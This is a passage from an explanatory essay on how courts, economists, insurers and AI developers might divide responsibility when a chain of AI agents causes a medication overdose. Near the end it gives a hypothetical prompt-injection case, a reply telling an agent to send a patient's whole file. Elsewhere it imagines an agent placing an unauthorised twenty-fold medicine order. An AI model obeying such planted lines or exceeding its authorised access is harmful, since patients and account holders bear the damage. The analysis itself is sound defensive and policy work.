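RecordRoute also scores each step separately by its wording, but it compares that wording with the task's. Its high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that it could trace a wrong unit from C to A.

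Training may still help when the new failures resemble the old ones. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that its trained model found the right agent in 81.0 per cent of runs and the right step in 63.3 per cent, on a different test from those above. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, found them in 54.3 and 32.7 per cent of the same runs. For a real accident, however, a general-purpose model may be the safer choice. In another comparison by Xu and Gao, a program that reads one step at a time found 65.7 per cent of planted errors but only 20.0 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of planted errors and 54.5 per cent of natural ones. That test included only 55 natural failures, so the exact figures are uncertain.

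The overdose would not need these methods. A person with the logs of all three companies could find the wrong unit in a few minutes, and the hard part would be getting the logs. Automated attribution is more useful for runs with a hundred steps or more. A tool that is right a third of the time can help an engineer, who can easily check the suggested step and move on if nothing is wrong there. A court should be much more careful, especially since some models name a culprit when the evidence cannot support one. Zhu and Pu gave models pairs of logs that looked identical although the error had begun in different places. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when instructed to answer only if the evidence was sufficient.

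### One failure, several culprits

All these scores are calculated as if each failure had one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure often has several. Three experts separately reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, exactly two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. In one example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first blames an early step, while another thinks it was reasonable to start by writing code.

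Some of this disagreement may come from one expert being stricter than another. The experts could also mark as many steps as they liked, so they were not all trying to name the one decisive error. But the three experts behind Who&When had similar trouble, and reached a single answer only by discussing the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. That is a sensible way to make a test, but the final answers don't show where the experts first disagreed.

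In and colleagues conclude that earlier tests made language models look worse than they are. When they instead compared the models' rankings of suspicious steps with the experts' rankings, most models did far better than chance. Their criticism of the tests is fair, but earning partial credit for a ranking is also easier than identifying one exact step.

Different definitions can also identify different agents. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the decisive error in the dosage example is C's because it came first. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, it is a later agent's if that agent had the job of catching the first error and missed a chance to do so. The decisive error is then A's if X gave A the job of checking doses, and C's if X did not. This makes sense for someone repairing the system, because it identifies the part that did not do its job. It would be a perverse rule for assigning blame,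 because X would look better for never having asked A to check anything.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, goes further in the same direction with his Downstream Principle. An agent that receives an output can choose whether to accept it, so it is responsible for that choice, and its owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. In the dosage example, this makes A responsible whether or not X built a check. Burgess also gives the end user "the final responsibility" for using the whole chain, which would create another moral crumple zone for the carer.

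### Degrees of responsibility

Causation can't determine which company is responsible, because several companies' mistakes may each have been necessary for the harm. Suppose the overdose would have been prevented if C had given the right unit, if B had compared the dose with the patient's record, or if A had checked the dose, and any of these would have been enough. Then X, Y and Z can each truthfully say that the patient would be fine if one of the others had not made its mistake.

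The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure each party's degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a change in this party's act would have changed the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's switch could change the result, so k is 5 and each supporter has a degree of 1/6. A party that did not cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

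In the dosage example, k is 0 for all three mistakes, because correcting any one of them is enough to prevent the harm. C, B and A therefore each have a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3, so they are not shares of the 100,000 euros. Because they are equal, they give a judge no reason to make one company pay more than another.

Suppose X gives A two checking programs, and both miss the wrong dose. If either program could have stopped the answer by itself, each again has a degree of 1. Suppose instead that X set A to stop only when both programs flag the answer, to reduce false alarms. Correcting one program would then have stopped the answer only if the other had also flagged it, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2.

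In the second arrangement, correcting only one checker's mistake would not have prevented the harm. Lawyers therefore need more than the simple test of whether the harm would have happened anyway, which would clear both checkers. Under a legal alternative, the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each checker's mistake meets this test because it was enough to let the wrong dose through. Halpern (2014) compares the NESS test with his own definition of a cause in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

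The measure also matches fairly well how people judge responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a counting game in which the measure predicted people's judgements better than a simple test of whether one person's performance made the difference. But it would be dangerous as a legal formula. X could make A less safe, and make every checker look less responsible, by using ten checkers and requiring all ten to object. If they all missed an error, each would have a degree of only 1/10.

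Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what someone knew before acting. They define a person's degree of blame as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

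X's blame depends heavily on which decision we judge. Suppose X believes that one answer in 10,000 contains a dangerous dose that only A's check would catch. The blame for passing on a single answer unchecked is then 1/10,000. But X made one decision to leave out the check for all of A's answers. Over 50,000 answers, the chance of at least one dangerous dose is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 99 per cent, so X's blame for somebody being injured is close to 1. It makes more sense to judge the design decision, since A cannot decide each evening whether to be careful.

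X might reply that it did not know the error rate was so high. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who did not know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is zero based on what he knew, but may be high based on what he should have known. The formula cannot determine which of these to use, because that is a legal question. Chockler and Halpern also leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, although they think moral judgements require both.

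### The responsibility tensor

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a way to calculate each party's share of responsibility. It starts with the party's causal contribution, which is the probability of the harm in the actual run minus the probability if that party's relevant decisions were removed or made harmless. A party that should have foreseen the harm gets a share proportional to this contribution, and a party that could not have been expected to foresee it gets none. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through better standards or monitoring.

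Suppose correcting C's unit would certainly have prevented the overdose, a dose check in A would have had an 80 per cent chance of preventing it, and a comparison by B would have had a 50 per cent chance. The contributions of C, A and B are then 1, 0.8 and 0.5. If all three companies should have foreseen the harm and institutions bear no share of the responsibility, Z's share is about 43 per cent, X's is 35 per cent and Y's is 22 per cent. If a court decides that Y could not have foreseen a wrong unit from C, Y's share drops to zero, Z's rises to 56 per cent and X's rises to 44 per cent.

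These shares come from a larger table called the "responsibility tensor", which has an entry for each combination of party, harm and kind of responsibility, such as law, professional duty or technical standards. Multiplying a party's entries by a weight for each kind of responsibility and adding the results gives a single figure for that party.

Much of this depends on human judgement, as Hu and colleagues accept. People have to decide what each company should have foreseen and how much each kind of responsibility counts. They also have to choose an alternative to compare with a company's decision. If B were removed from the chain, A might find a better records agent, a worse one, or none at all, and Y's contribution would be different in each case. Hu and colleagues want the companies to record their weights and obligations before they deploy a system. This is reasonable for companies with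 a contract, but X and Y had no chance to agree on anything.

The experiments do not show that a computer can fill in the table. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from the first part of a run whether an agent would fail, and the monitors did much better than chance. In one kind of run that often failed, the agent had typed an unsuitable search query. They attribute this to the skill developer, who they say failed to set limits on searches. The monitor's predictions showed only that such runs often fail, not whether a better query would have helped. Hu and colleagues themselves decided that the skill developer was responsible.

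The tensor is still useful as a list of what people need to decide. Two experts who disagree about Y's share could use it to see whether their disagreement is about what B's comparison would have caught or about what Y should have foreseen.

### Privacy, trade secrets and control of the logs

Better logs would make this easier, but they would also create risks. To record what A received, X has to store the carer's question and whatever A read about the patient, possibly including a full list of medicines. After 50,000 questions, X holds a large collection of medical information that someone could steal or misuse.

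X could delete sensitive details such as the patient's name and address, but it has to keep the dose and its unit, because an investigator needs them. When Zhu and Pu removed the details of what each component had decided, none of the five models could find where a failure began. This was partly by design, because the removal made pairs of runs look identical even though their failures began in different places. Deleting the dose and its unit would remove the same kind of detail from the record of the overdose.

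Trade secrets cause a similar conflict, because the most useful logs include an agent's instructions, its tools and the design of the system around it, and companies often want to keep these from competitors. In tests by Chen and colleagues, leaving out this information reduced accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred from 30 to 23 per cent, while leaving out the agents' inputs reduced it to 19 per cent. An independent expert could examine the confidential parts without sharing them with the other companies.

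Logging also costs money, which large companies can more easily afford. Hu and colleagues respond that lack of trust holds agents back more than the cost of good records would. That may be true for the industry as a whole, but a small toolmaker like Z still has to pay for storage. A short record of each hand-off would cost less than a full trace and be enough for many simple cases.

The most serious problem is that each company keeps the records that could be used against it. Z may have lost C's log, changed it, or never kept one. The EU's disclosure rules help only against a company the patient has identified and sued. Hu and colleagues propose judging a company by what a reasonably informed firm in its position should have foreseen, so that it gains nothing from keeping poor records.

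At each hand-off, two companies can also record the same message. If Z's log shows that C returned "5 mg" and Y's log shows that B received "5 ml", at least one of the logs is wrong, and a signed copy of C's answer could show which. The companies could also send a fingerprint of each message to an independent body at the time, so that any later change to the message would create a mismatch. They would need to add some random text before making the fingerprint, because a message as short as "5 ml" is easy to guess from its fingerprint. None of these records would show what happened inside B between receiving C's answer and writing the summary, which only Y could have recorded.

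Even accurate records may be deleted too soon. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the patient has three years to sue under the product liability rules. Even if the logging duty applied to C, Z could delete its record of the answer long before the patient's lawyer learned that Z existed.

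## How to divide the loss so that the right party checks

A company that expects to pay for the next overdose has a reason to prevent it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on this incentive in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This usually means placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A court then doesn't have to decide which precautions were worthwhile, because the party that bears the loss weighs the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent.

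The party that can prevent harm most easily may be at either end of a chain. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* points out that one design change can spare every user from having to take constant care. But the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a stockbroker using a general-purpose AI model can prevent breaches of securities law more easily than the model's developer, partly because the broker already has a compliance team.

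### Who should make the test

Suppose one answer in 100 from C causes a loss of 1,000 euros, so the expected loss is 10 euros per answer. Z could test each answer for 3 euros, which would cut the chance of a loss to 0.2 per cent. The home-care firm could pay a pharmacist 12 euros to review each one.

Z's test costs 3 euros and saves 8, so it is worth running. The pharmacist's review is not worth its cost of 12 euros, because it would save at most 10 even if it caught every error.

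But Z will look at its own costs. If it bears 30 per cent of any loss, the test saves it only 2.40 euros, and it won't spend 3. A company that cares only about money takes a precaution when

s × R > k

where s is its liability share, R is the reduction in the expected loss, and k is the cost of the precaution. Z therefore needs to bear more than 3/8 of the loss, or 37.5 per cent.

Suppose A can run the 13-cent dose check from the earlier calculation, which catches 80 per cent of dangerous doses. It would also save 8 euros here, which makes X the cheapest avoider. Bearing less than 2 per cent of the loss is enough to give X a reason to run it. With the check, only 2 euros of expected loss remain. If Z's test misses errors independently of A's check, it could remove 1.60 euros of that, so it is no longer worth its 3-euro cost.

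The economist Ronald Coase argued that if everyone could bargain freely, it would not matter who bore the loss at first. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates this with steam trains that set fire to a farmer's crops. A railway that is liable for the fires can pay the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, if that is the cheapest remedy. Similarly, a home-care firm that bore the whole loss could pay Z 5 euros per answer to run the 3-euro test, and both would gain.

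This can work between companies that already deal with each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its model, and describes a case in which making the provider liable raises its fees but leaves everyone's investment in safety unchanged. But the home-care firm has never heard of Z, so it can't bargain with Z. Where the law places the loss therefore matters a great deal in a chain that forms while a carer waits.

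### When more than one company should take care

Sometimes two precautions are worth taking. Suppose A's check produces more false alarms and costs 1 euro, while Z finds a cheaper test for 1.20. The costs per answer are then:

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Z's test only | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| A's check only | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
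| Both | 2.20 | 0.40 | 2.60 |

Both companies should act, but each precaution saves only 1.60 once the other is in place. Z therefore needs to bear at least 75 per cent of the loss, and X at least 62.5 per cent. These shares add up to 137.5 per cent, so no fixed division of the loss gives both companies a reason to act.

Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). He considered a team whose members produce a joint result and can't observe how hard each other works. No way of dividing the whole result among the members gives all of them enough reason to work, because each does all of their own extra work but gets only part of the benefit. One remedy is for an outsider to take money from the team when the result is poor. For a chain of agents, a regulator could do this by fining the companies on top of the damages they pay.

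Another remedy is to make only the companies that skipped a worthwhile precaution pay. If A checks the dose but Z doesn't test, Z bears the whole remaining 2 euros, so it would rather spend 1.20 on the test. Likewise, X would rather spend 1 euro than bear 2.

*OSP Liability Rules* (Pelled and Goldboim, 2026) suggests that if both companies fall short, the harm should be divided in proportion to what each saved by falling short. Z saved 1.20 and X saved 1, so Z would pay about 55 per cent and X 45 per cent. With these numbers, each company does better by taking care, whatever the other does. But the court has to know what each company's precaution costs and whether the company took it. If both companies were careful, neither pays, and the remaining 40 cents of expected loss falls on the patient.

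*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which an expert, such as a doctor, uses an AI system. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert can't see how much it has invested. The expert can pay to check the system's answer, but the check catches only some errors.

If the expert is liable, the expert checks as much as is worthwhile, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because customers won't pay more for an improvement they can't see. Making the developer liable gives it a reason to invest, but the expert may then check too little. De Chiara and colleagues prefer to make the expert liable only when the expert's check is critical and liability would lead the expert to do it. As AI systems become more accurate, they favour moving liability to the developer.

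Their model also shows that when one company takes care, another can have less reason to. A liable developer that expects the expert to catch 80 per cent of errors has a fifth of the incentive it would otherwise have to make the system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues considered making the expert liable if it doesn't check, and the developer liable if the expert does. This rule requires evidence that the expert checked, which a log could provide if the expert can't easily fake it.

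More liability does not always make users more careful. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a model in which doctors can use AI too much when their liability is low, too little when it is moderate, and too much again when it is high, because liability also changes how developers design the system.

### Four rules for the same loss

This comparison of rules uses the first set of numbers again, in which Z's test costs 3 euros and saves 8, the pharmacist's review costs 12, and A has no cheap check. As in the first section, a court would put 60 per cent of the fault on Z, 30 per cent on Y and 10 per cent on X.

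| Rule | Does Z make the test? | If a company is bankrupt | If nobody can identify Z | If contracts shift the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the last deployer, the home-care firm | No, it bears nothing | The patient gets nothing if the firm fails | The firm still pays | The firm may recover some of the loss from X |
| All on X, the orchestrating agent's developer | Only if X insists on it | The patient gets nothing if X fails | X still pays | X may pass the cost to the firm or to Y |
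| Joint and several liability with recourse | Yes, it saves 4.80 | The other liable companies cover the missing share | X and Y cover Z's share | The patient's claim stays the same, but the final shares change |
| Shares by fault only | Yes, it saves 4.80 | The patient loses that company's share | The patient may lose 600 euros | Z may get Y to cover its share |

Making the home-care firm liable for everything is simple, and the patient knows whom to sue. De Chiara and colleagues cite an earlier model by Hay and Spier in which making only the user of a product liable works perfectly if users can afford to pay and can see how much the maker has invested in safety. A small home-care firm may not be able to pay a large claim, and it can't see what Z tests. It would be liable for accidents it couldn't prevent at a reasonable cost.

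X is in a better position because it writes the rules by which A chooses other agents. It could restrict A to records agents whose suppliers test their answers, and it would gain from paying up to 8 euros more for each answer from such an agent. This has much the same effect as a liability firebreak imposed by law. But if Z never deals with X and X can't recover anything from it, Z still has no reason to test.

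Joint and several liability protects the patient best. Rules vary on how the remaining companies divide a bankrupt company's share, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that American law usually divides it in proportion to their fault. If Z is bankrupt, X's share rises from 10 to 25 per cent and Y's from 30 to 75 per cent. Many American states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 50 or 51 per cent of the fault. Under such a rule, only Z would owe the whole sum, so if Z were bankrupt, the patient could collect only 400 of the 1,000 euros, from X and Y.

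Dividing the loss only by fault shifts the risk that a company is bankrupt or missing to the patient, who had no part in choosing any of the companies. The result also depends heavily on how a court sets the shares. This division may still seem fairer to X, which never has to pay for Z's mistake.

Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in invented accidents involving generative AI. About 36 per cent put some of the blame on the AI system. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or to the person using the system. In 26 of them, the victim or user received more than a proportional part.

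The participants answered an online survey alone, and a jury that heard evidence and debated it might decide differently. But the result is worrying for the carer, who was using A. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. That would help a patient if the blame moved to a carer who can't pay, but not if it moved to the patient, because courts deduct the victim's own share first.

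Fault is also hard to divide when nobody can establish whether C or B introduced the wrong unit. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) draws on the American rules for cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor owes a share unless it proves otherwise. Under a similar rule, Y and Z would each have a good reason to keep logs. The paper also discusses shared compensation funds, such as the American vaccine fund, which makes about 60 per cent of its awards through settlements with no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund would protect the patient, but Z would have no reason to test unless testing lowered its contribution.

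In the dosage example, the most sensible combination is to let the patient claim the full loss from X and let X recover from any company that skipped a worthwhile precaution. Z then has a reason to test, because X could recover from it if it didn't. If X can't find Z or Z can't pay, X bears the loss, but X can stop A from using such suppliers. The patient could still go uncompensated if X goes bankrupt, unless X has insurance or the patient can also sue Y and Z.

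### Why a legal share may not be enough

A company may expect to pay much less than its legal share. Roughly, the share that affects its decision is

legal share × chance that the claimant can find it × fraction of its share that it would really pay

Suppose Z's legal share is 60 per cent, but claimants can trace an error to it only half the time. Its expected share is then 30 per cent, and it won't run the 3-euro test. Z also won't run the test if it is legally responsible for the whole loss but has only 300 euros, or has a contract that limits its payment to 300 euros. Increasing Z's legal share would not help in these last two cases, because it is already 100 per cent.

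*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a general model in which companies that deploy AI choose how much to verify. They verify too little whenever they bear less than the full loss, and stop altogether as their share approaches zero. The paper treats compulsory insurance, audit trails and proof of origin as ways to raise that share.

Anonymous agents and poor companies need different remedies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law must at least be able to connect an agent to the people behind it. That would make a claimant more likely to find Z, but Z would still need money or insurance to pay.

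Contracts can weaken incentives even when every party is known and solvent. They usually cap liability at a year's fees, so Y may recover only a small part of a large loss from Z.

### Too many hand-offs

Companies also decide how many hand-offs a task will have. In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Hoshino models how liability affects this choice. A regulator first sets a liability share, γ, between 0 and 1. Developers then decide where to divide a sequence of work between agents. Each hand-off can lose context, require extra auditing and make it less clear who is responsible for the result. The developers bear only a fraction γ of the cost that their hand-offs impose on others.

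Hoshino proves that when γ is below 1, developers create more hand-offs than would be best for society.

Developers who bear only part of the cost of harm may make hand-offs that cost more than they are worth. Suppose successive hand-offs bring benefits of 6, 4, 2.50 and 1.60 euros, and each costs other people 3 euros. Only the first two are worth making, and together they yield a net gain of 4 euros. If developers bear half the cost, each hand-off costs them 1.50 euros, so they make all four. The net gain then falls to 2.10 euros, even though every hand-off is profitable for the developers.

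In Hoshino's model, the proportion of value lost in this way follows a simple formula and does not depend on how long the work is, how productive the agents are, or how costly hand-offs are overall. The best value of γ may still be below 1, because enforcing liability costs money. The regulator should raise γ until the gain from fewer unnecessary hand-offs no longer covers the extra cost of enforcement. At the best γ, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost reduces the loss to about a quarter, which is a good argument for cheap, standard records of hand-offs.

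Hoshino makes the simplifying assumptions that the work is a sequence and that developers choose how to divide it. To prove that there is a single stable outcome, Hoshino also treats the number of hand-offs as continuous, as if a chain could have two and a half of them. In the dosage example, by contrast, A and B chose their suppliers while the job was running, and neither X nor Y knew how long the chain would be.

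A regulator also can't use a single liability share to work out how to divide a particular loss between X, Y and Z. The share reflects how much loss hand-offs cause others, but not whether Z's test or A's check is the better precaution. Bankruptcy, anonymity and limits in contracts would all reduce the liability developers actually bear, so a regulator that set γ at 0.8 might get the behaviour it expected at 0.3. Hoshino's results are theorems, and nobody has yet measured the costs a regulator would need to know to choose γ for a real chain.

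The result gives a reason not to assume that long chains are efficient just because companies build them. But fewer hand-offs are not always safer. If X had let A guess the dose instead of using a specialist records agent, the chain would have been shorter, but the patient would probably have been worse off.

### Who answers for an agent in a user's account

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose how to divide responsibility for agents that act inside a person's online account. They define a delegation right as the account holder's right to let an agent do what the holder could do manually. The right covers only the tasks permitted by the holder, who can withdraw it at any time.

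Zhang and Xu compare three arrangements. If the platform has full control, it can block agents after users and developers have invested in them, which discourages that investment. If the user has full control, the agent's provider may spend too little on safety, because other people bear some of the risk. Under their preferred system, a platform must admit certified agents but may block any that are uncertified or break the rules.

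They would divide the main responsibilities as follows:

| Party | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the agent's authority, unsafe automation under its control, missing logs and misleading safety claims |
| Platform | Unfair exclusion of certified agents and careless security |
| Account holder | Knowingly authorising a malicious agent, giving fraudulent instructions or overriding required warnings |
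| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews, and failure to update standards after known risks |

Suppose, in the version of the dosage example where A reorders medicine, that A uses the patient's pharmacy account to order twenty times the usual amount. X would be responsible if the patient had authorised only a monthly supply, or if A's lack of a quantity check counts as unsafe automation. The patient would not be responsible just for choosing A. This is a better answer than product liability law gives for a purely financial loss.

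But the proposal names only one agent provider and does not determine how X should divide the loss with Y and Z. Making certifiers liable only for gross negligence also gives them little incentive to check carefully. The three security audits that passed the trojan skill may have been careless but not grossly negligent.

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their economic model does not lead to a particular liability rule. They follow a principle close to Calabresi's, that responsibility should go to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. They also suggest that providers of high-risk agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond before certification. That would help victims when the provider is bankrupt, which a list of responsibilities alone can't do.

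### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance pays the victim, but it can also remove the incentive to test. If Z pays the same premium whether or not it tests, the 3-euro test saves it nothing. If the insurer can verify the test, it could charge about 10 euros per answer without the test and 2 euros with it, before its own expenses. Testing then saves Z the full 8 euros in premium.

Until recently, many companies' ordinary liability policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded it, as Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?*. But in July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. Another, CG 35 08, applies to injury and damage from a company's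 products or completed work, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*.

The insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were already in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). These are records of insurers' filings, so they don't measure how many customers have lost cover. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the insurer Berkley has introduced an even broader clause, called "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)".

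The overdose could easily fall within CG 40 47. Rosanes explains that the exclusion applies even when AI plays only a small part in the work, so it may not help the home-care firm that C, an ordinary lookup tool, produced the wrong unit. The firm may lose its cover even though it built no AI. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that the definitions don't distinguish a company's own AI tools from services that other companies provide.

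The firm may not notice that it has lost cover for AI until it makes a claim. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally says many companies have lost this cover, but most have not bought AI-specific policies. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem, but the filings support her general point.

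Cyber insurers have been less restrictive. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most are clarifying how their policies apply to AI, and only some are discussing exclusions. But these policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in. If A uses access the patient gave it to order too much medicine, there may be no such event, so the policy may not pay.

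Some insurers now sell cover for these gaps. According to Claims Journal, Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL offer policies for AI risks such as false outputs and poor performance. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a separate liability policy for small firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy, but this would not help an injured patient (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*).

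Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised 10 million dollars to monitor its customers' agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer that also runs the checks has a direct financial reason to make them work. But the industry has few past claims from which to calculate a fair price.

The hardest risk to insure is one mistake that affects many customers. Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that passes thousands of defective products before anyone notices. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 home-care firms, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a 1,000-euro loss, and charges each firm 20 euros. If the losses are independent, the premiums will fall short less than once in 500 years. But if every firm relies on C and the losses all come from a single shared fault, the insurer faces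 a 1 per cent chance each year of a million-euro loss, with only 20,000 euros in premiums to cover it. That insurer would have a strong reason to find out who makes C and to insist that Z test it, even though no single home-care firm could do so.

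## What agents are now trained to do with other agents' outputs

A court or an insurer can give X a reason to make A check doses, but the language model inside A was trained by its developer, not by X. That training largely determines what A does with B's answer when X's instructions don't cover the situation. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both have a clear rule about instructions that appear in another agent's answer. The dosage example is a different problem because it depends on a wrong fact.

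### Who can give Claude and GPT instructions

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Claude takes instructions from "principals": Anthropic, the operators that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. It should usually trust them in that order. Other agents can take part in a conversation without being principals. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs", and Claude should treat any instruction in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them and then do what the user wants.

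An AI agent can be a principal, because the role depends on its place in the conversation and not on whether it is human. When one instance of Claude splits a task among other instances, it acts as their operator or user, so it has authority over these sub-agents. The results they return are conversational inputs, which give them no authority over it.

If A and B both ran on Claude, B would normally treat Y as its operator and A as its user. A would treat B's reply as information. A should be courteous to B but wouldn't have to follow B's instructions, and it could become suspicious if B showed ill intent. C is probably an ordinary program, so rules for language models don't improve its answers.

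OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2024 version ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer, the user and finally tools, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It treated instructions inside tool outputs and attached files as information. Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the order still ended with "untrusted text" in early 2025. Users and developers rank much higher. The October 2025 version told the model to obey them unless an instruction fell into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer (OpenAI, 2025).

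OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged. The new version adds that GPT, as the document now calls the model, should not get around a restriction by delegating. If X had barred A from ordering more than a month's supply of medicine, A would not be allowed to ask another agent to place a larger order.

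| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Is an instruction in a tool result binding? | No, it is information | No, it is information |
| What applies to delegation? | An orchestrating agent acts as its sub-agents' operator or user | GPT may not use delegation to get round a restriction |
| How should the model use what it receives? | Trust established tools unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and be sceptical of unreliable websites | Adjust to the context without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request |
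| When should it ask a person? | When a request is genuinely ambiguous | When clarification is needed, or when the person might not endorse the request on reflection |

The two companies differ more in approach than in these particular rules. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to train good judgement, while Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. But OpenAI also asks for good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make most sense where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical. By that test, a rule should probably govern doses of strong painkillers.

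*Claude's Constitution* settles who has authority between orchestrating agents and sub-agents, but it has much less on what a sub-agent should report about its sources. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticizes it in passing for hardly considering communication between agents, which is a little harsh given the passages on authority. Askell and colleagues expect to give more detailed guidance on long tasks and systems of several models, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* mentions supplementary guidelines that cover tool integrations.

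Both documents describe goals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. Their document covers only Anthropic's general-access models. A chain that picks its agents while running may include models from several developers, and A can't tell from B's published description which rules, if any, B's developer trained it to follow.

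Askell and colleagues also say that a company building on Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so takes on responsibility for making sure its platform uses Claude appropriately. If A ran on Claude, that company would be X. These terms may help Anthropic in a dispute with X, but the patient never agreed to them.

### A wrong dose contains no instruction

Refusing to obey instructions in an untrusted output is different from checking whether the output is true. Suppose B's reply contained the dose and a line telling A to send the patient's whole file. A well-trained model would ignore that line but might still pass the dose to the carer without checking it.

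"Evening dose: 5 ml" contains no planted instruction for A to refuse, so A could pass every test of resistance to such instructions and still cause the overdose. An agent could also check every dose against the normal range and still obey a malicious instruction in the same message.

Anthropic's guidance does touch on whether outputs are true, but the words "clear evidence" are a problem. The label on the bottle is clear evidence that 5 millilitres is wrong, but A has that evidence only if it reads the label and does the multiplication. The guidance covers how Claude should respond to signs of a fault, and leaves it to Claude's judgement whether to look for them. It is also unclear how the guidance applies to B, an agent that A found a second ago through a description that Y wrote, because B is neither a well-established programming tool nor a low-quality website.

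The advice on asking a person has the same limitation, because C's answer in the main version of the case is perfectly clear but wrong. In the variant where C returns only the number 5, the answer is ambiguous and B should say so, but another habit can get in the way. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects models working as agents to fill in details missing from their instructions while carefully controlling their effects on the world. This is sensible for instructions, since a carer who asks for "the evening dose" doesn't want to be asked which evening. But a model that is good at filling gaps in a request may also fill a gap in the data, for example by adding "ml" to the 5 because it is a very natural unit for liquid medicine.

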